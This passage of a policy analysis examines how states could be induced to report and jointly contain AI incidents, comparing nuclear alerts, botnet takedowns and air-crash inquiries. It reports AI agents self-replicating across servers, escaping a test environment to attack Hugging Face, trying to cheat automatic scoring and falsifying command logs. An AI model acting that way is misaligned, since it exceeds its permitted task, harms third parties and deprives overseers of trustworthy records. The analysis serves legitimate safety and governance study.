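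Use is harder to measure because there seems to be no published count of notices under the mandatory article alone. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) gives the closest figure, 35 events that member states communicated through the agency's alert system in the year to June 2025. The agency learned of 178 events in 2024, but that number includes earthquake alerts and media reports, and most were minor. More than 220 further posts on the alert system concerned Ukraine. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, said in 2022 that everything the agency had done there to help and to inform other countries had gone through the framework of the two conventions.

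Requests for help are rare. The IAEA's *International assistance* describes a procedure in which the agency coordinates help only after an official request. *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2020, lists 23 assistance missions from 2005 to 2020, with between zero and three each year. The IAEA recorded more than 3,200 events in the same period.

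The one mission in 2020 went to Lebanon after the explosion in Beirut's port. Lebanese scientists had already found no unusual radiation, and the government wanted foreigners to confirm it. Four experts from Denmark and France and four IAEA staff did so, which helped to reassure the public. Lebanon had little to hide, and an independent opinion was very useful to it. A frontier state might want similar help after a false rumour that one of its models had escaped, but that would give it a reason to invite outsiders in only when there had been no incident.

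The system is still not fully dependable after forty years. Both conventions require contact points to be available continuously, yet only 42% confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51% the year before. The email from OpenAI that went unread in Australia was therefore less unusual than it looked. The assistance convention also obliges all 129 parties to identify the experts and equipment they could send, but only 43 had registered them.

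### Radiation is easier to detect than a stolen model

Sweden could expose the Chernobyl accident because radiation crosses borders and anyone with an instrument can measure it. After Fukushima, 37 countries other than Japan sent readings to the IAEA, and 54 countries now share readings through its monitoring system. Scientists can also tell from the mixture of radioactive substances whether they came from a reactor or a bomb, and can use the wind to work out roughly where they started.

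AI incidents leave much patchier evidence. Stolen model weights emit nothing that a neighbouring country can detect. An agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves traces, but they may look like the work of an ordinary hacker or, as in the Medicare case, escape the victim's notice. The frontier state's q is therefore much lower than the Soviet Union's was, at least for thefts and for escapes that haven't yet done visible damage. Moscow stayed silent even though discovery was nearly certain, so a government with a good chance of never being found out will need a stronger reason to report.

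This suggests that monitoring is a better first use of partners' money than rewards. The prospect of firefighting advice had not led the Soviet Union to disclose the accident since Sunday, but Sweden's instruments revealed it in a morning. An AI equivalent would need many potential victims to compare records of attacks, and it would still miss a theft until somebody used the stolen model.

The helpers were also different because they were seldom the recipient's competitors in the technology that had failed. Chernobyl's graphite reactor was a Soviet design that Swedish and West German companies did not want to copy. Fukushima Daiichi's reactors were based on an American design, so American engineers had few secrets left to learn from them. The United States and Japan were also allies. Companies like Areva and Kurion were suppliers that Japan could pay.

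In AI, the outsiders who best understand a failing frontier model mostly work for its developer's competitors. An OpenAI engineer who helped a Chinese laboratory contain a model could learn how that laboratory trains its models, and a Chinese engineer helping OpenAI could do the same. The assistance convention's rule that helpers may use what they learn only for the assistance would offer little reassurance, because nobody can check what an engineer remembers. The Soviet Union turned down American help even though the United States had no interest in building that type of reactor. Beijing or Washington would have more reason to refuse a rival's help with an AI model, because the rival would want to learn how the model works.

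## When does containing a spreading AI system require other countries?

A government needs foreign help to contain an AI system once copies are running in other countries. Even the United States can't lawfully send its own police to seize a computer abroad, so it would have to ask the other country for help and reveal at least part of what had happened. No government appears to have faced this problem with an AI system yet, but police have faced it many times with botnets.

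A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected, usually without the owners noticing, and control remotely. The criminals can use it to steal bank passwords or install ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. The servers that send the orders may be in a few countries, the infected computers in a hundred, and the criminals in another.

### How a takedown works

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords around the world until police broke it up in 2014. Caldwell, in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus*, a speech by the head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, described the operation:

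1. Map the servers. On 7 May, Ukrainian authorities working with the FBI seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk.
2. Get legal authority. On 28 May, a US court allowed the FBI to redirect the infected computers and collect the information needed to identify them.
3. Seize servers at the same time. From 30 May, police took servers in Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
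4. Redirect the infected computers. Investigators made them contact a server set up under the court order instead of the criminals' servers. The criminals fought back all weekend but lost more than 300,000 machines.
5. Clean up. American officials passed on victims' details so that others could help them remove the software.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* estimates that the botnet included between 500,000 and a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. It credits police from 11 other countries, including Australia and Japan, and more than a dozen companies with helping.

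Emotet, a botnet that criminals could hire to get into other people's computers, was even more international. In January 2021 the United States, Canada, Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands took control of its several hundred servers, according to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) by Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

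The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains how foreign police cut criminals off from computers infected with Emotet. The police replaced the Emotet software on servers in their own countries with a file that blocked the criminals from communicating with infected computers, which would download it at their next automatic update. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, fewer than 3% of them in the United States.

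Since 2024 a changing group of countries has run Operation Endgame, a series of takedowns aimed mainly at the software criminals use to get into computers in the first place:

- In May 2024 seven countries took part. Authorities took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 internet domains, and police arrested three people in Ukraine and one in Armenia, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- In May 2025 seven countries took down about 300 servers, according to Riehle (2025), in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*.
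- In November 2025 the operation involved ten countries, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025). heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* (2025) gives the total as 1,025 servers.
- In June 2026 eight countries disabled 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the authorities cleaned nearly 15,000 compromised websites.

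The response to Conficker relied on blocking domain names rather than on police raids. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) discovered in November 2008, infected millions of machines in more than 190 countries, according to the encyclopedia article *Conficker worm*. Infected machines looked for instructions at internet addresses that changed every day. One version drew on 50,000 new addresses daily, across 110 domain endings such as .com or a country's own code. Security companies, researchers and the registries that run those domains formed a working group to block the addresses before the worm's author could use them.

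iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group counted keeping the author from controlling the botnet as its main success. Its main failure was that it couldn't clean the infected computers, and nobody identified the author. Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, a presentation by the organisation that coordinates domain names.

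### What the other countries supplied

| Contribution | Example | Why one state couldn't supply it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Servers on their soil | Ukraine copied the GameOver Zeus servers | The FBI has no power to seize a machine in Kyiv |
| Legal authority | Foreign police replaced the Emotet file | An American warrant does not authorise a search abroad |
| Control of domain names | Registries blocked Conficker's addresses | Countries have their own domain registries |
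| Contact with victims | Response teams worldwide received details of Emotet infections | More than 97% of the infected machines were outside the United States |

Some steps needed less help from other countries. The American court order let the FBI redirect computers infected with GameOver Zeus wherever they were. Private companies can also fill gaps in the law. SC Media reports that the security company Team Cymru helped block Emotet servers that authorities couldn't legally seize. But even with excellent investigators, the United States needed partners in every one of these police operations.

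This makes help from foreign authorities an unusual inducement to report. Partners can give a government compute or a vaccine even if it reports nothing, so they have to decide whether to withhold it. But police can't search for a runaway model until somebody tells them what to look for and where, so their help depends on a warning without anyone having to threaten to withhold it.

A frontier state could try to avoid this by describing the runaway system as ordinary criminal software, which might work for a day or two. But police who seize and copy a server, as Ukraine's did, would probably find a very large AI model on it, and they would want to know who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to attribute the attack so that they could shape the international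 response. The state where the system escaped could often identify who was responsible sooner than anyone else.

### Networks that came back

In April 2021 police removed Emotet from all the infected computers they could reach, but it was back by November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on machines TrickBot had already infected.

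Companies working together took down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point, but TrickBot was the most widespread malicious software again in three months of 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a seven-country operation against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers. Qakbot was a target again in May 2025, this time of Operation Endgame. DanaBot, another target that month, later resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

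Many operators also live where the police won't arrest them. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run GameOver Zeus and asked Russia to act. Lincoln Daily News (2014) pointed out that Russia does not extradite suspects, so he might never face arrest.

Neither Russia nor China is listed as a participant in the operations against GameOver Zeus and Emotet or in the June 2026 phase of Endgame. The United States has partners who have practised this work with it, but China would have to rely on less familiar partners or on the United States. A promise of help with seizures abroad is therefore probably less believable to China than to the United States.

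### How far does the comparison hold?

Recent tests show that AI models can copy themselves between computers under easy conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into test servers and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the attempts it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for a model Anthropic had released nine months earlier. In a separate trial, a small open-weight model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

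The researchers built each target with one easy flaw and no defences, and told the agents where to find it. Few servers on the open internet have chips that could run the models. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that the speed of improvement was new but that it was too soon to panic. Air and colleagues also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself in its tests. The more immediate danger seems to be a person deliberately releasing a self-copying model, and police would face much the same problem as they do with a botnet's operator.

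A spreading AI system is easier to shut down when few machines can run it. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the United States could probably contain an escaped American model of that size with little foreign help. But if a large Chinese model spread outside China, most of the machines able to run it would belong to American companies, and China would need help from its main rival.

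Small models would be harder to contain. Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that such models may be able to spread across cheap devices, such as television boxes, within months. None of the small models they tested could complete the whole process, but a larger Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did so in four of five trials on a simulated network of eight machines. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026.

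Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, was unconvinced. In a post on X that Nolan's article quotes, he wrote that the researchers' own software launched the programs, which had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. His criticism is valid but limited. The experiment shows what a model can do after it has access to a device, but provides little evidence about how often it would gain that access.

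These small models also don't fit the reporting problem well. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so if one starts spreading, the government of the country that produced it may know no more about it than other governments do. It would need their help but might have no information they lack to offer in return.

Unlike most botnets, AI copies also have no controller. Emotet's operators controlled 1.6 million computers through a few hundred servers, so police in a handful of countries could cut off infected computers everywhere. An AI model that has copied itself in full can keep running without orders, so redirecting its messages would not stop it, and somebody would have to disable every copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once such copies were loose, no party could enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved.

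A frontier state would therefore need help from more countries than it would against a botnet, including some it has never worked with. If even one refused, the model might be able to spread again, just as Emotet did through machines infected with TrickBot. Cooperation also carries a risk, because a state that seizes a copy of a frontier model could keep it, so the United States would hesitate to tell China where to find one.

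A system that adapts would be even harder to contain. Adaptation doesn't always defeat a takedown, as GameOver Zeus's operators improvised countermeasures over a weekend and lost. But human operators have to write new software for unfamiliar devices, whereas Zhou and Freeman found that a small model could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan reports that when copies left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% to as high as 84%, so delay would give the system time to improve as well as to spread.

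Rented hardware could make a spreading AI system easier or harder to contain. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes an AI system that moves to outside hardware, where its developer can no longer turn it off. The company renting out the hardware still can, often without a court order, and it knows where the machine is. But it may see only a paying customer, and nobody has a malfunctioning computer to report. The provider would need a description of what to look for, and the model's developer is the obvious source.

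### Before and after the system leaves the country

Suppose small copies double every three days, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before telling Australia. A few telephone calls might be enough to deal with 100 infected devices, but in 29 days those 100 would become about 80,000.

Copies on powerful servers could spread much faster at first. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, though suitable machines would soon become scarce. The Emotet takeover followed a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). People helping to contain an AI system would need to have already agreed on contacts, forms of evidence and legal powers.

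A government will still be tempted to wait and see whether its own engineers can solve the problem quietly. How tempted depends on what it would lose by waiting. Take the frontier state from the earlier examples, with a disclosure cost of 50, and suppose foreign help would prevent 40 units of harm at home today but only 10 in a month. If the engineers succeed, waiting saves the state 50. If they fail, it has to disclose the incident anyway and loses 30 units' worth of help. Leaving aside leaks and penalties, the state does better to report at once only if

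50 × (chance of quiet success) < 30 × (chance of failure),

which means that the chance of quiet success must be below 37.5%.

Suppose partners also offer a reward of 10 for an immediate report. The government then reports at once if it puts the chance of quiet success below 50%. The table compares this with a system that is still inside one laboratory, where foreign police have nothing to seize.

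| Where the system is | Loss from asking a month late | Reports at once if quiet success is less likely than | With a reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one laboratory | 0 | Never | 20% |
| Copies in other countries | 30 | 37.5% | 50% |

A government whose model is still inside the laboratory will usually think its engineers have much better than a 20% chance of keeping it there, so it would not report the incident even with the reward. Once copies are abroad, the government should become less confident of containing them alone as delay becomes more harmful, and the same modest reward could persuade it to report.

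The prospect of help with foreign seizures gives a frontier state a reason to report only after its AI system has escaped. This timing suits the state better than its partners, who would most like to hear while the system is still in the laboratory, when they could warn their power companies and cloud providers to prepare. Partners could still gain a lot from a report on the first day after the escape rather than the thirtieth. To encourage early reporting, they could agree in advance to act on an incomplete report and to start looking for the model without requiring proof that it had crossed the border.

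### Could companies or one government act alone?

AI companies are trying to make outside help unnecessary. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such procedures could stop an agent on OpenAI's own machines, and a cloud provider could independently stop one in its data centres, including those abroad. If an escaped model reached only a few large providers, their engineers might remove it in an afternoon without involving a foreign government.

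The botnet cases suggest that companies can do a lot to disrupt a network but have trouble eliminating it. They removed 94% of TrickBot's main servers, but the network recovered. The Conficker group kept the worm's author from taking control of the infected computers, but the computers stayed infected. Companies can't arrest anybody or compel a hostile hosting firm to hand over a server, and they often can't reach the owner of an infected television box. Removing 94% of the servers might achieve very little against an AI model that can restart from one surviving copy.

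A powerful state could also break into foreign machines secretly. Schaffer, in a cybersecurity newsletter, mentions an operation by US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, while discussing how quickly criminals recover from such interventions. Doing the same to thousands of computers in dozens of countries would be illegal in many of them, and a country that noticed might take it for an attack. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines the more drastic options of shutting down the global internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area. A state could in principle do either quickly and alone, but it would badly damage its own economy and everyone else's. Asking a prosecutor in The Hague for help would be far less disruptive.

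A secretive government may still try private containment first, because a developer can warn cloud companies without its government formally notifying anyone. But the companies would have to tell their engineers what to search for, and some would have offices, customers and legal duties in the countries with the infected machines. Each additional company makes a leak more likely, so a government that relies on them to contain a widespread escape may soon have little secrecy left.

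## Can a joint investigation show that an incident was an accident?

Suppose an AI agent built in China damages a power grid in Texas. The Chinese government says the agent escaped from a test and nobody ordered an attack. The US government can't tell from the damage whether this is true, because an agent sent by a spy agency might leave much the same traces. China could give its explanation through the incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026, but it couldn't prove the explanation that way.

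A joint investigation, in which American or neutral experts examine the laboratory's records with Chinese experts, might provide some proof that an incident was an accident. It would be an unusual inducement, since it gives the frontier state no chips or models. Instead, it reduces one of the risks of reporting, that the victim will mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

### What accepting an inspection tells the victim

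Openness is informative if it is cheaper for an innocent state than for a guilty one. In an invented example, Washington starts out thinking there is a 0.3 chance that the damage was an attack. It expects an innocent Beijing to accept inspection with probability 0.8, and a guilty one with probability 0.1, because inspectors might find the order. If Beijing accepts, the chance of an attack falls to

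0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.05.

If Beijing refuses, the chance rises to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66.

An innocent state may refuse a joint investigation to protect its secrets, and a guilty state may accept one because the inspectors will see so little.

| Situation | Innocent state accepts | Guilty state accepts | Chance of attack after acceptance | Chance of attack after refusal |
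|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection mainly deters the guilty | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Secrecy deters the innocent too | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Inspectors see too little to deter anyone much | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

When secrecy deters innocent states from accepting a joint investigation, Washington should expect a refusal 83% of the time. After a refusal, it would put the probability of guilt at 0.33, barely higher than before it asked. A thorough inspection helps somewhat with the few states that accept. If inspectors would find proof in half of the guilty states and never accuse an innocent one, a clean report would lower the probability of guilt from 0.18 to about 0.10.

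Accepting inspection can substantially reduce the reward a state needs to report an incident. The frontier state in the earlier examples loses 50 by disclosing an incident, so it needs a reward of more than 33.5 to report. Suppose part of that loss is expected retaliation, equal to 60 multiplied by the probability the victim assigns to the incident having been an attack. If inspection lowers that probability from 0.3 to 0.05, the expected retaliation falls from 18 to 3 and the total loss from 50 to 35. The state then needs a reward of more than 23. But if the inspectors would learn secrets worth more than 15, the state is better off refusing inspection.

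### Were the doubters persuaded?

Governments have disputed the causes of plane crashes and disease outbreaks for decades, and four of these disputes show how much an investigation depends on access to evidence.

| Dispute | What outsiders could examine | Did it persuade the doubters? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A Soviet account in 1988, then witnesses and autopsy material from 1992 | Some in 1988, wrongly; most after 1992 |
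| Korean Air Lines Flight 007, 1983 | The flight recorders, from 1993 | Largely, ten years late |
| Flight PS752, shot down by Iran in 2020 | The flight recorders, but little military evidence | No |
| Origin of COVID-19, studied in 2021 | Summaries of patient data and short laboratory visits | No |

Civil aviation has the most developed rules for letting foreign countries take part in an investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each of them can send a representative. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2025), these representatives can visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence, attend the reading of the flight recorders and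 take part in discussions of the cause. They may not reveal anything about the investigation without the lead country's consent.

The representatives also see the draft report. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says that they normally have 30 days to comment and that the investigators should append any comments they reject. A sceptical government can therefore put its objections in the same document as the findings.

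Countries whose only connection to the crash is that their citizens died in it have far weaker rights. Their experts may visit the scene and receive the final report, but they see only facts that the lead country has cleared for publication.

It is unclear who would lead an AI investigation modelled on air-crash investigations. The damaged server, the nearest thing to a crash site, is in the victim's country, but the developer holds most of the evidence. In the Medicare case, Australia would have led an inquiry into records that were all in California. It would have needed full access to them, just as the country where an aircraft was built must share what it knows with the country where it crashed.

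Annex 13 works less well in practice than its text suggests. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) cites industry data showing that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report. Criminal proceedings are the most common cause of delay, but cases involving suspected hostile acts or defence secrets, which most resemble an AI incident between rivals, make up a disproportionate share of those that never produce a full public report.

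The dispute over Flight PS752 was about almost the same question that Washington would have about the Texas grid. Iranian missiles destroyed the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran led the investigation into its own armed forces and called the shooting a mistake, blaming a misaligned radar and an error by the missile operator. WDEZ, an American radio station, reported that Canada's Transportation Safety Board found this a "plausible explanation" but said Iran's report lacked evidence for it. Ukraine called the report a cynical attempt to hide the real reasons. Foreign investigators were present when French technicians read the flight recorders in Paris, but the cockpit recording couldn't show why the missile crew fired.

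The Government of Canada's *Flight PS752* describes the problem as one in which "the perpetrator ends up in charge of the investigation." After years of lobbying by Canada and the victims' families, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, approved new guidance in March 2026, which applies from November 2028. A country with a conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, or invite ICAO and third countries to observe. The amendment also says that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims welcomed it, but delegation remains optional, and Stovold and colleagues point out that states face no sanctions for ignoring the rules.

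### Two Soviet secrets

A Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 after the airliner strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet government insisted that the plane had been spying. The flight recorders could show whether the plane had strayed by accident, and the Soviet navy had recovered them by late October. The government told ICAO that it had not found them, and sent ships on a fake search to mislead the Americans and Japanese. A secret memo advised withholding the recordings because the West could use them to argue against the Soviet account.

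Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, released the secret papers in 1992, but the disclosure was gradual. The Moscow Times' *Questions About KAL 007* reported that Japan and South Korea found the first documents "unsatisfactory", and the recorder containers that Yeltsin gave South Korea that November had no tapes in them. ICAO did not receive the tapes until January 1993.

The investigation that followed is the best precedent for a neutral inquiry. A French laboratory read the tapes in front of representatives of Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ICAO sent a team to all four countries, and in Russia the team met three of the divers who had searched for the recorders. The tapes showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after it left Alaska, so precisely that only the autopilot could have been steering. ICAO concluded that the crew had gone off course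 by accident and had not known about the fighter. Conspiracy theories survived, but Sayle (1993) treated the main mystery as solved in *Closing the File on Flight 007*, a New Yorker article.

The Sverdlovsk case shows that a friendly presentation can mislead. In April 1979 at least 66 people in the Soviet city died of anthrax. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, while Washington suspected a leak from a military laboratory that was making biological weapons in breach of a treaty. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the meat explanation, and several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. The Soviet Union had chosen all the evidence, so it could safely appear open even though it was guilty. This is the third row of the earlier table, in which acceptance gives the victim little information.

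Meselson took a team to the city in 1992, after Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. The secret police had removed hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes. The team proved its case without entering the military compound. It interviewed victims' families to find out where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran downwind from the compound on 2 April 1979, and animals had died in villages further along the same line.

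Evidence the host didn't control was thus more convincing than evidence it had selected. But the government that had hidden the truth didn't decide to reveal it in either case. Foreigners got real access only after the Soviet Union collapsed and its successor had less reason to protect the secret.

### The mission to Wuhan

The WHO's study of where COVID-19 came from brought together 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. The international experts reached Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and spent half of their four weeks there in quarantine. They spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the main laboratory suspected of a leak. They asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received only summaries.

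The international and Chinese teams had to agree on their joint report on the origins of COVID-19, which called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later said that his Chinese counterparts had accepted a mention of the laboratory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, complained about delay and lack of access to original data. The WHO's director-general said the assessment of the laboratory had not been extensive enough. China rejected a plan for further work that included laboratory audits. In 2025, a WHO advisory group still could not rule out an accident because China had not provided the information the group had requested.

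None of this proves that China had a leak to hide, because an innocent government might also refuse to let foreigners audit its laboratories. Outsiders can't tell which kind of government they are dealing with. The study may even have increased suspicion among people who saw it as a performance. For a frontier state that had a real AI accident, a weak inspection could therefore be worse than none, since it would reveal some secrets without convincing the victim.

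In this dispute, as in Sverdlovsk, an accident was the embarrassing explanation. An inspection after an AI incident can likewise reduce the risk of retaliation but make it more certain that the state will be blamed for losing control of a model.

### METR inside OpenAI

The closest AI example is a private inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when many of them got out of the test environment, worked together and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

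OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the two sides agreed on terms.

Their access grew over three visits:

- From 29 to 31 July they received about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. On the last day they also got a full copy of the message board that the agents had used to coordinate.
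- On 5 and 6 August they questioned staff about how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. Checks by both sides later indicated that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.
- On 15 and 16 August they received nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final collection of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in to help the other agents.

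All or nearly all of the agents began with ordinary tasks from a hacking test, under instructions that limited them to one specified weakness in the target software. Their recorded reasoning shows how they went from those tasks to attacking Hugging Face, which helps show whether a person ordered the attack. A victim government would find such a record far more useful than a minister's assurance, if it could be sure the record was genuine and complete.

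METR couldn't be entirely sure of either record, partly because AI agents can sometimes edit the evidence of what they did. OpenAI vouched that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw nothing to contradict this. But the agents had worked out how to falsify their records, and in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. All the examples METR found were small tests, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board significantly.

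The inquiry had other gaps. METR could not use the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI's terms for the inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its internal investigation. METR also did not check OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also working for OpenAI.

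Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much to trust the result. One argued that nobody should call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR again. Another replied to a similar complaint that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgments, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers had these doubts even though almost nobody accused OpenAI of a deliberate attack, so American officials would probably be much harder to convince if the same report came from a laboratory in Hangzhou.

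### What would investigators need to see?

Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account of the break-in left open, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how and when the company noticed the breach. A joint investigation by states would need to answer these questions and also look for evidence that someone had secretly ordered the incident.

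| Evidence | What it could show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test instructions and settings | Whether someone aimed the agent at the victim or left it a way out | Methods for testing dangerous abilities |
| Transcripts of actions and reasoning | How the agent reached the victim | How the developer trains its models |
| Server and network logs | What staff did, and when | The layout of the developer's defences |
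| Use of the model | Whether it would do the same again without orders | What else it can break into |
| Staff interviews | What people knew at the time | Unreleased research |
| Messages between the developer and its government | Whether an agency was involved | Intelligence operations |

The messages would be the best evidence of whether an incident was an accident or an attack, but they are also what a government is least likely to share. Even complete access to the laboratory might not reveal an order that somebody gave in person. The transcripts are the best substitute. An agent's reasoning tends to refer back to its instructions, so a secret order would be hard to remove without leaving traces. But an attacker could give an agent an innocent task in a badly secured test and hope that it escaped toward the intended target. No transcript would expose that plan, though unusually weak security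 around the test might raise suspicion.

OpenAI's redactions give some idea of what a developer most wants to protect. OpenAI let METR's team read more than a thousand complete transcripts on site, but limited METR to publishing 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning and removed details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. OpenAI was evidently more worried about what a small non-profit would publish than about what it would read. A Chinese laboratory hosting American officials would worry as much about what the officials read as about what they published.

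### Neutral inspectors on the host's premises

Sending neutral inspectors instead of the victim's officials reduces that worry, which should make an innocent state more likely to accept. The inspectors may tell the victim only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether they found any sign that the incident was ordered. The victim then has to trust their competence as well as their honesty. France could read a cockpit tape for ICAO because the technology was standard and not secret. Experts on frontier models are harder to find outside competing companies and countries allied with one side.

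Neutral inspectors would also need a lot of computing power. Three people couldn't read so much material in six days, so METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI gave it free. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on it. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. A neutral team in a dispute between states should bring a different model. China would object to sending its laboratory's transcripts to an American company's servers, so an open-weight model on a machine with no internet connection would probably be the easiest for both sides to accept.

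If investigators work in the host's building, the raw records stay there, but the host can choose what to show them. The first 285 transcripts illustrate this danger, even though OpenAI seems to have chosen them in good faith. METR's method of checking the larger set would also be useful between governments. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for six more.

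Both sets of records came from OpenAI, which limits what the check proves. A victim state would have its own records. Inspectors could have the developer hand over its transcripts first, then pick random events from the victim's server logs and see whether the transcripts account for them. A developer that had withheld the most damaging agents' transcripts would not know which events the inspectors would pick. This would catch missing transcripts, but not an order that was never recorded in them.

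Developers could make their logs harder to forge later by regularly giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs' contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them. Developers would have to take the fingerprints while the agents were working, since one taken a month after an incident would only show that the logs hadn't changed since then.

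The remaining difficulty is that an investigation may take too long. METR needed four weeks with a cooperative host, and Annex 13 allows a month for a preliminary report, but a government that believes it is under attack may decide how to respond within days. An offer of inspection can arrive much sooner than the findings, and in the first example it lowers the chance of an attack from 0.3 to 0.05 before the inspection begins. The offer has this effect only if it is hard to withdraw. If the two governments had already agreed on who would inspect, what they would see and what they could take away, an innocent state would have less reason to refuse, and a state that did refuse would find it harder to use secrecy as an excuse.

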